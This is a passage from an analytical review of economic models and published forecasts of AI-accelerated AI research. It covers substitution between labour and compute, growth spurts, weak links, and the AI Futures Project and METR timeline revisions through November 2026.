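Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed compute, which cut r by two thirds, belongs to the middle row. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because it would mean that progress accelerates even with a constant number of human researchers.

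To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then compared compute per employee with wages and the rental price of chips.

The first version of the model uses the amount of research compute directly and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of a leading model, on the theory that larger models need larger experiments. It gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

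Whitfill and Wu also report larger errors from a Monte Carlo simulation, 0.66 for the first version and 0.42 for the second. Even with these, the 95 per cent intervals lie on opposite sides of 1, at about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second.

The same data can support both results. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and a company responds by using four times as much research compute per employee. Compute per employee has doubled twice after one halving of the price, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's leading model also needs four times as much training compute as before. Each near-frontier experiment then costs twice as much relative to wages, and the company can run only as many per employee as before, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

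The first version uses better data. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. Even the 2024 ratio is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

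On the other hand, if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ changed a great deal. The first version is also less robust than its standard error suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. A different way of calculating the price of compute gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold.

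The next table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Increase in research labour | Research effort at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.89 | At σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | No change | 2.9-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1,000-fold | No change | 16-fold | 330-fold |
| Million-fold | No change | 76-fold | 320,000-fold |

At σ = 0.89, research effort can rise at most about 325-fold, which rules out a lasting acceleration as long as ideas get harder to find. But research effort could grow a great deal before reaching that limit, so a σ just below 1 could still allow several years of very fast progress.

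Better algorithms don't relieve the shortage in the second version, because they reduce the compute needed for training and for experiments in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments could relieve it. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a leading model is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments as it could at full size. But a constant factor doesn't change the condition for acceleration, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider such improvements plausible but say that settling the question requires more data.

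### Why an acceleration might come in spurts

The law of motion treats λ and β as constants. Cunningham and colleagues let the elasticities change, because AI will probably help with some algorithms much more than others. In their example, building a model takes two processes whose compute costs add up. If the efficiencies of the two processes are A1 and A2, overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

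Suppose AI helps researchers improve only the second process, which at first uses 90 of every 100 units of compute. Research effort on it rises in proportion to A, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, so r = 5. The table shows the total compute used and the growth rate of overall efficiency.

| Gain in A2 | Total compute cost | Gain in A | Effect on A of a 1% gain in A2 | Growth rate of A, against the start |
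|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None | 0.90% | 1.0 |
| 2-fold | 55 | 1.8-fold | 0.82% | 1.4 |
| 6-fold | 25 | 4-fold | 0.60% | 1.9 |
| 20-fold | 14.5 | 6.9-fold | 0.31% | 1.3 |
| 100-fold | 10.9 | 9.2-fold | 0.08% | 0.3 |

The growth rate almost doubles, peaking when A has risen fourfold, and then falls to a third of its original value. By then, nearly all the compute goes to the first process, which AI has not improved. A forecaster who measured the elasticities at the start and assumed they would stay constant would have predicted endless acceleration.

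Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it could still be large. In this example A can rise at most tenfold, but if the second process had started with 99 per cent of the compute, the limit would be a hundredfold. A new spurt could begin if AI learned to help with the first process. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model less expensive to run, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

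### Is AI progress one quantity or several?

Most models use a single number, A, to describe AI software. Chan and colleagues use the standard law of motion but admit that it is unclear how A should combine different kinds of progress. They consider two cases.

In the first case, all progress makes AI cheaper to run, so research effort doubles when A doubles. In the second, all progress makes training more efficient, and the developer uses the gain to build a more capable model, so the number of AI researchers stays the same but each is better. To get the same equation, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still doubles when A doubles, though they call this assumption potentially questionable.

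Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic. If λ is set to 1 and r is kept the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

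The assumption about capability matters much more. The table holds λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 and varies only how much a doubling of training efficiency adds to the effective number of researchers.

| Effective researchers after each doubling of A | Course of progress | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | Each doubling takes 14% longer than the last | Never |
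| 2 times as many | Each doubling takes 24% less time | 17 months |
| 3 times as many | Each doubling takes 57% less time | 7 months |

No measurement currently favours one row over the others. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that gains in capability could be worth more than they assume if many weak researchers can't replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, so it doesn't convert one into the other.

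A model may also need more than one measure of capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy does not.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how the benefit they get from better algorithms changes over time. Suppose the feedback is strong enough that a 1 per cent gain in A raises the amount of new efficiency found each year by 1.2 per cent. A accelerates because 1.2 is above 1. But if each 1 per cent gain in A also reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities to A by 0.3 per cent, the corresponding figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9. This is below 1, so their growth slows. This could happen if AI needs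 scarce data to improve at practical work but can learn to optimise algorithms without it.

A forecast of narrow progress is therefore a poor guide to economic change. It could also mislead forecasters about the investment loop, because companies can't fund more chips from capabilities that earn little revenue.

### Apples out of reach

In the software loop, twice as many AI researchers are always better than half as many. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, question this by comparing an AI agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot is cheaper than a person but can only reach the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within its reach, the share left on the tree is:

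apples remaining = h · e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−k_H·x_H)

x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and k_H and k_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term describes the lower branches, and the second describes the upper branches, where agents have no effect.

Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and pick them five times as fast as people for the same money. Suppose also that people working alone would need $69 million to pick half the apples. The cheapest plan is to spend $36 million on agents, which clears half the tree, and then switch to people. After that single jump, progress returns to the human pace, with each further halving of the remaining apples costing $69 million. Running a second copy of the agent adds very little, because the first has already picked most of what either could reach.

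A model with a single stock of ideas can't represent how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Two fields with the same number of ideas left offer an agent very different opportunities if those ideas are easy to find in one field and hard to find in the other.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from early 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a training method invented by people cut the time by 21 per cent, while two improvements by AI agents saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty equate an agent's work on such problems to about a week of professional effort in one passage and about a month in another, so the estimate is very rough. AI agents have improved since then. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, though OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed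 some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

Each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier generations could not, causing another jump. The jumps become self-sustaining if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to more than double the time horizon of the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered. Cunningham and Shetty offer this version of the model only as a proof of concept. They expect frequent releases to make overall progress look smooth, so smooth progress would not rule out their model.

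### Weak links in the economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential, so output depends on the scarcest ones, or "weak links". These tasks have to be done again every year.

In their model, automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. The speed of this process depends on which historical trend the model follows. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but even then only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

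The equations make the acceleration slow in both cases, but whether there is an explosion this century depends on which historical pattern is used. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They identified the tasks machines took over each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this a "heroic measurement".

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to weak links. If so, closing the gap would require evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks hold back the rest. More precise estimates of r would not close it. Chan and colleagues say that such evidence doesn't yet exist for AI research.

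### A threshold that progress can cross twice

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts changing feedback and delays into one model. The central quantity works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χ·a / d

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity. χ is the share of this effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and d is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R_AI is above 1, and its effect fades if R_AI is below 1. When a, χ and d are constant and capability is the logarithm of A, χ·a corresponds to λ and d to β, so R_AI is the same as r.

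As with r, the threshold doesn't depend on the current speed of progress. R_AI can rise above 1 long before anyone notices an acceleration, because each improvement takes time to make research better. If a development cycle takes half a year and R_AI is 1.1, the effect of an improvement takes at least 3.6 years to double, however much research effort is available. At an R_AI of 2, it could double in half a year.

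Self-amplification can also end. In Burtsev's main scenarios, χ rises as AI improves, but research gets harder as the current approach nears its limits. R_AI therefore rises and then falls. The table gives results for several values of a. One threshold stands for broad competence and the other for much greater ability.

| Recursive gain, a | R_AI at the start | Highest R_AI | Years to broad competence | Further years to much greater ability |
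|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 3, R_AI barely exceeds 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches broad competence. R_AI stays below 1 throughout the next stage, yet that stage takes 12 years instead of 72. A forecaster who knew only whether R_AI was above or below 1 could therefore say little about dates.

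These dates are not forecasts. No direct estimate of a exists, and Burtsev chose its values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The thresholds are also illustrative, and the 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys.

Weak feedback in several companies can also combine, as it does between software and chips. If each of three companies has an R_AI of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.2 from each of the other two, the combined value is 1.1, which a model of a single company would not show.

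### Running several models side by side

Modellers can test how much a model's form matters by putting the same parameters into several versions. The next table uses Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, and each row changes one assumption of the standard model.

| Assumption | Result with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| Labour can make up for scarce compute (σ above 1) | Accelerates, and is ten times as fast after about 17 months |
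| Labour supplies a constant third of research effort (σ equal to 1) | Slows down |
| Labour can't make up for scarce compute (σ below 1) | Slows down in the end |
| AI improves only the processes that use 90% of compute at the start | Accelerates until A has risen by about 60%, then slows down |
| Each doubling of A adds only 50% to effective researchers | Slows down |

The range for r matters in some of these rows but not in others. Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals for the three fields run from about 0.4 to 3.2. In the first row, some values in that range produce a slowdown and others produce rapid acceleration, while in the third row none produces a lasting acceleration.

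Averaging the versions into one answer can be misleading. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ average about 1.24, which is outside both 95 per cent intervals. Because this value is above 1, using it would remove the compute bottleneck from the forecast.

Averaging the probabilities from each model avoids this mistake but requires a weight for each model. Equal weights favour whichever approach has the most published variants, and many of these models share the same law of motion, so they aren't independent evidence. Past accuracy is a weak guide to the weights, because the models' predictions differ most for conditions that have not yet occurred. Whitfill and Wu report both of their estimates and do not declare either version correct. A decision-maker may still need a single probability, in which case the modeller can publish the weights and each model's result with it, so that readers can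 apply their own weights.

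## How far do published AI timelines rest on their feedback assumptions?

The most widely quoted AI timelines depend heavily on assumptions about feedback, and small revisions to those assumptions have moved them by years. Many of these timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. When the group assumed that AI would speed up research less in the early stages, it moved its forecast for full coding automation several years later. In November 2026 it moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research.

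### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and cheaper. It uses two methods. One extends METR's trend in time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. The other starts from the date when AI reaches top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the gaps between those tasks and real engineering. The forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the results for events outside the model, such as geopolitical ones.

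The time-horizon method uses a starting horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder would have, and the time each doubling takes. If the doubling time is constant, the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a great place for a forecast to start. But the model also allowed each doubling to take less time than the last. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave this a 45 per cent chance even before counting any help from AI with research.

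The model accounted for AI's help with research separately, by multiplying the pace of research by a factor that grew as AI improved. In the public discussion of the model, one person guessed in advance that this factor moved the expected arrival of the superhuman coder from about 2031 to 2029. A commenter argued that most readers did not realise how much both methods depended on such speed-ups. Other speed-ups were hidden in inputs such as the doubling time expected once AI had mastered RE-Bench.

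### What titotal's critique found

In June 2025 the writer titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main claims was that the accelerating curve gave almost the same predicted date for the superhuman coder whatever the starting data.

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doublings take no more than 50 months in total, however many there are. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach one working year, or 2,000 hours, from three starting points.

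| Starting time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 45 months | 31 months |
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 144 months | 48 months |

Starting from 15 milliseconds instead of 4 hours lowers the starting point almost a million-fold. This delays the result by more than eight years if the doubling time is constant, but by only 17 months if each doubling takes less time than the last. Under the second assumption, an AI that could do nothing useful would apparently be about four years from doing a year's work by itself. Participants in the discussion made the same comparison to test the model's accelerating runs.

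One of the forecasters conceded that the result for very short horizons was probably wrong. They would have given rapid acceleration a much lower chance if AI's horizon had still been that short, so they had in effect tied the shape of the curve to the current horizon. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, since nobody needed to run the model from a horizon of 15 milliseconds. But it also means that the date in the accelerating runs came mostly from the assumed rate at which doubling times shrink, rather than from METR's measurement of the current horizon. The historical trend gave little direct evidence about that rate.

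Lifland revised the model on 7 May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. The changes noticeably lengthened his timelines but left a substantial chance of superhuman coders by 2027. He later agreed to make several more changes in response to titotal. He also acknowledged that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely if the doublings did not get shorter on their own.

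AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some of the criticisms helped the project develop its next model, although that model had a very different structure. The LessWrong version of the response defends the starting value of 1.1 for the multiplier that represents AI's help with research. The forecasters had got roughly the same value when they compared current research with research that had essentially no AI assistance.

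### Must a time horizon become infinite?

The case for an accelerating curve rests partly on how the time horizon is defined. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite. AI Futures Project concludes that the trend must reach infinity in finite time. A physicist replied that AI needs only a horizon longer than anything a person could achieve in a lifetime, which an ordinary exponential trend can also reach.

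The physicist is right that superhuman ability does not require an accelerating curve. Starting from four hours and doubling every five months, the horizon would reach a 40-year career in about six years. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, it would take a little over three years.

The definition also doesn't determine when acceleration begins. A time horizon could grow exponentially for years and become infinite only when AI learned the last skill that long tasks require. A forecast for the next three years depends on whether each of the next few doublings takes less time than the last, and an eventual infinite horizon is weak evidence of that.

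### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its first model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will automate coding and how quickly superintelligence will follow. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one had, in significant part because it assumed weaker feedback, with smaller research speed-ups before that point. The group used much of the same evidence for both models.

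The main milestone in the new model is the automated coder. AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency:

E = C_train · S

S corresponds to A, algorithmic efficiency, in the law of motion. The original version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The forecast date is when the leading company reaches that amount, so it depends on how fast compute grows and how fast AI-assisted research raises S.

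Once AI has automated coding, the model relies on another feedback, through research taste. This is the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and learning from the results. Better taste gets more progress out of the same experiments. Let m be the number of doublings of research taste for each doubling of effective compute. If training compute and the number of experiments both stay fixed, taste rises as S^m, and the growth rate of S follows:

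(dS/dt)/S ∝ S^(m−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if m exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The group calls this a taste-only singularity because taste alone sustains the acceleration. The condition has the same form as λ > β, but λ measures how useful extra researchers are, while m measures how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments as it improves. Researcher counts therefore can't be used to estimate m.

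Lifland's parameter choices give a 38 per cent chance of a taste-only singularity. Many runs that don't meet the condition for one still reach superintelligence quickly, and the median run takes five years to go from an automated coder to superintelligence.

Lifland's own median for this stage is two years, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, is a year and a half. Both are shorter than the model predicts. Lifland subtracts three years from the model's result based on his judgement, so readers can't reproduce his published view by running the model with his parameters.

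The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on how strongly time-horizon growth accelerates, the current doubling time, and the horizon the automated coder needs. Suppose the horizon has to double 11 times and the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, all 11 take 27 months. They take 44 months if the doubling time is constant, and 74 months if each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last.

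### A simpler model from METR

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, examines a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The effect is this large partly because the factor applies to effective compute, not directly to time. If later doublings need more effective compute than earlier ones, they may also come when companies can no longer expand their compute as quickly, which would compound the delay.

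Kwa thinks this degree of sensitivity is unjustified. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the factor well, and that rough estimates of uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work) would narrow the forecast much more. His own, simpler model predicts 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

Kwa simplifies partly by treating research taste and software engineering as the same kind of work. His model leaves out the AI Futures Model's later phase, in which superhuman taste speeds up research further, so he offers it as a forecast of when AI will automate coding or research, not of how quickly superintelligence would follow. The model avoids estimating m, but it can't replace the part of the AI Futures Model that depends on m.

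Kwa's date of 2032 is for AI doing 99 per cent of all AI research and development, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder forecast for 2028 or 2030. AI could automate coding several years before it reaches Kwa's milestone, so both forecasts could be correct.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The group revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Its published medians switch from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, so the table lists the milestone for each. A company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

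| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The April post attaches no such condition to its medians.

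AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the change in April, including new data. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and results had arrived for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, partly because of these data and partly after re-examining older results. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5.

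Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model's performance was new evidence, but no measurement showed that one year was the right requirement.

A simple calculation helps separate the two changes. It assumes that the 80 per cent horizon starts at one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the doubling time is constant.

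| Change made | Time to reach the required horizon |
|---|---|
| None: three years required, doubling every 5.5 months | 69 months |
| Shorter doubling time only | 50 months |
| Lower requirement only | 60 months |
| Both | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the reduction, depending on which change is counted first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. Lifland's forecast supports this division because it moved at least as much as Kokotajlo's, even though the April post lists no change to Lifland's requirement.

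In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with their original scenario and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July 2026, based on a preliminary analysis. At 65 per cent, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This adjustment stretches the scenario's calendar but leaves the shape of its acceleration unchanged. The comparison covers a period when feedback was weak, so it provides little evidence about whether the strong feedback later in the scenario is realistic.

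### A different yardstick in August

In their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method more than their predicted dates. Their timelines are only slightly shorter, but they are somewhat more confident in them. They describe two serious weaknesses in their use of time horizons. First, nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether a finite one would be enough. Second, experts disagree strongly about how much time-horizon growth should accelerate as effective compute increases.

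They therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. They prefer coding uplift, the kind of measure Kwa had recommended in February. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder.

For example, suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today (an uplift of 1.5), an automated coder would make them 10 times as fast, and uplift minus 1 doubles every six months. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 0.5 to 9, which takes just over four doublings, or 25 months. If the true uplift today is only 1.25, it takes one more doubling, so the automated coder arrives six months later. If today's uplift is 1.5 but the automated coder's is 20 instead of 10, the delay is about six and a half months.

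These errors are much smaller than the difference between 2028 and 2049, which is a good reason to prefer uplift to time horizons. But the calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 will keep growing exponentially. The forecasters later wrote that an exponential might be too conservative and that the engineers' own reports of uplift might be too optimistic.

### Why the dates moved in November

The November revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone had raised the pace of progress about 1.7-fold (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

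Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If labour supplies a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assume, and λ is 1, labour would have to become almost five times as productive to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress also depends on compute, so even that productivity gain might not be enough to speed it up 1.7-fold.

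All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi quotes a statement that Lifland's earlier median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030.

These dates come from the AI Futures Model with its old parameter distributions, after discarding runs that did not match the estimated speed-up. Several simpler methods were also used.

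| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's reported levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if a software-only singularity occurs | Some time in 2027 |
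| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume no further speed-up from automation but still give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Future feedback therefore matters less for this milestone than it did in the original AI 2027 model. The AI Futures Model gives an earlier date partly because it includes future automation and partly because its runs usually start with better research taste.

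The AI Futures Model's forecast becomes later if the runs must also match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs that match only the November figure. Selecting runs on that figure alone had favoured those in which feedback was growing unusually fast.

The parameter distributions stay the same and runs are discarded based on new data, but those data consist largely of METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI caused 80 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, the AI-driven part would be 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. If AI caused only 20 per cent of a 2-fold speed-up, the AI-driven part would be 1.15-fold.

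There is a serious case for a much lower share. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress on the capabilities index also became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to AI coding assistants, which were still weak. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. It may have got the same gain from large-scale reasoning training a year later, in which case the feedback is weaker than the November revision assumes.

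The forecasters' own model had made such a large speed-up seem very unlikely, and they could not firmly establish why. They considered both different parameter values and changes to the model itself. If the equations are wrong, keeping only the few runs that happen to match the November estimate won't correct them, and the dates after 2027 could be badly off. Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent.

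### What agreement between models means

Six methods that give dates within about a year and a half of each other look like strong evidence. They would be if their errors were independent. For n equally uncertain forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average, as a fraction of the variance of one forecast, is:

[1 + (n − 1)·ρ] / n

If six forecasts have equally variable and independent errors, the error of their average has one sixth the variance of a single forecast's error. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the fraction is five sixths, so averaging all six reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would.

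Nobody has measured the correlation between the November methods, but it is probably high. The same group chose all of them, and several depend on METR's estimate of the speed-up or on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early.

A straight line for research taste and a full simulation both point to 2027 if the estimated speed-up is right. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular equation, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

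Two older forecasts, the AI 2027 model and the original AI Futures Model, also share an input. Both relied on METR's time horizons, so neither could confirm that those horizons predict real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they don't. Using data on OpenAI's internal use of AI, he reports that the length of task AI could complete at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend predicted.

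Real research tasks are a better test of these forecasts than another model built on the same benchmark. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while the November revision is based mainly on Anthropic. AI could be speeding up research a great deal at Anthropic while progress on real tasks at OpenAI remains slow, so Naam's figures weaken the case for a general acceleration without directly contradicting METR's estimate.

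## Can measurements of current AI research narrow the range?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research, but probably not enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. In the most explicit calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback has a little over half the strength needed. Their result depends on how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable, which nobody has measured well.

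### A calibration with three terms

For the software loop, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, which combines many benchmarks.

One estimate of the returns to research, r, comes from dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The estimate assumes that research effort has too, since staff numbers and the stock of chips both grew at about that pace. This makes r about 1.

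For the effect of efficiency on capability, they compare the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, which is 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. They assume that doubling efficiency adds as much as doubling compute. (This would be wrong if the gains from new algorithms depend on scale, which researchers still dispute.)

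The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three terms then gives about 0.56.

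The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain doesn't quite correspond to the 16 points.

But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the last eight points brought nearly all the gain, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has probably been growing. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in the METR research note and describe it as a first draft.

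### How published inputs move the threshold

The next table, which does not appear in the paper, uses simple arithmetic to repeat the calculation with other growth rates. The estimated yearly efficiency gain is 1.5-fold for the first stage of training at small scale, 2.5-fold for the same stage at large scale, and tenfold for the whole process of building a model.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point, if effort triples each year | If effort grows fivefold each year |
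|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 61% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 27% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 23% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 11% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the requirement falls to 7 per cent. The rough estimate of 9 per cent would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research effort raises the requirement, because it means each unit of effort has produced less progress.

Research effort may well be growing more than threefold a year now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much of research spending goes to running these agents. Even if it were only 5 per cent, growth at that rate would mean that total research effort grew about 4.5-fold a year, rather than threefold, for as long as it lasted.

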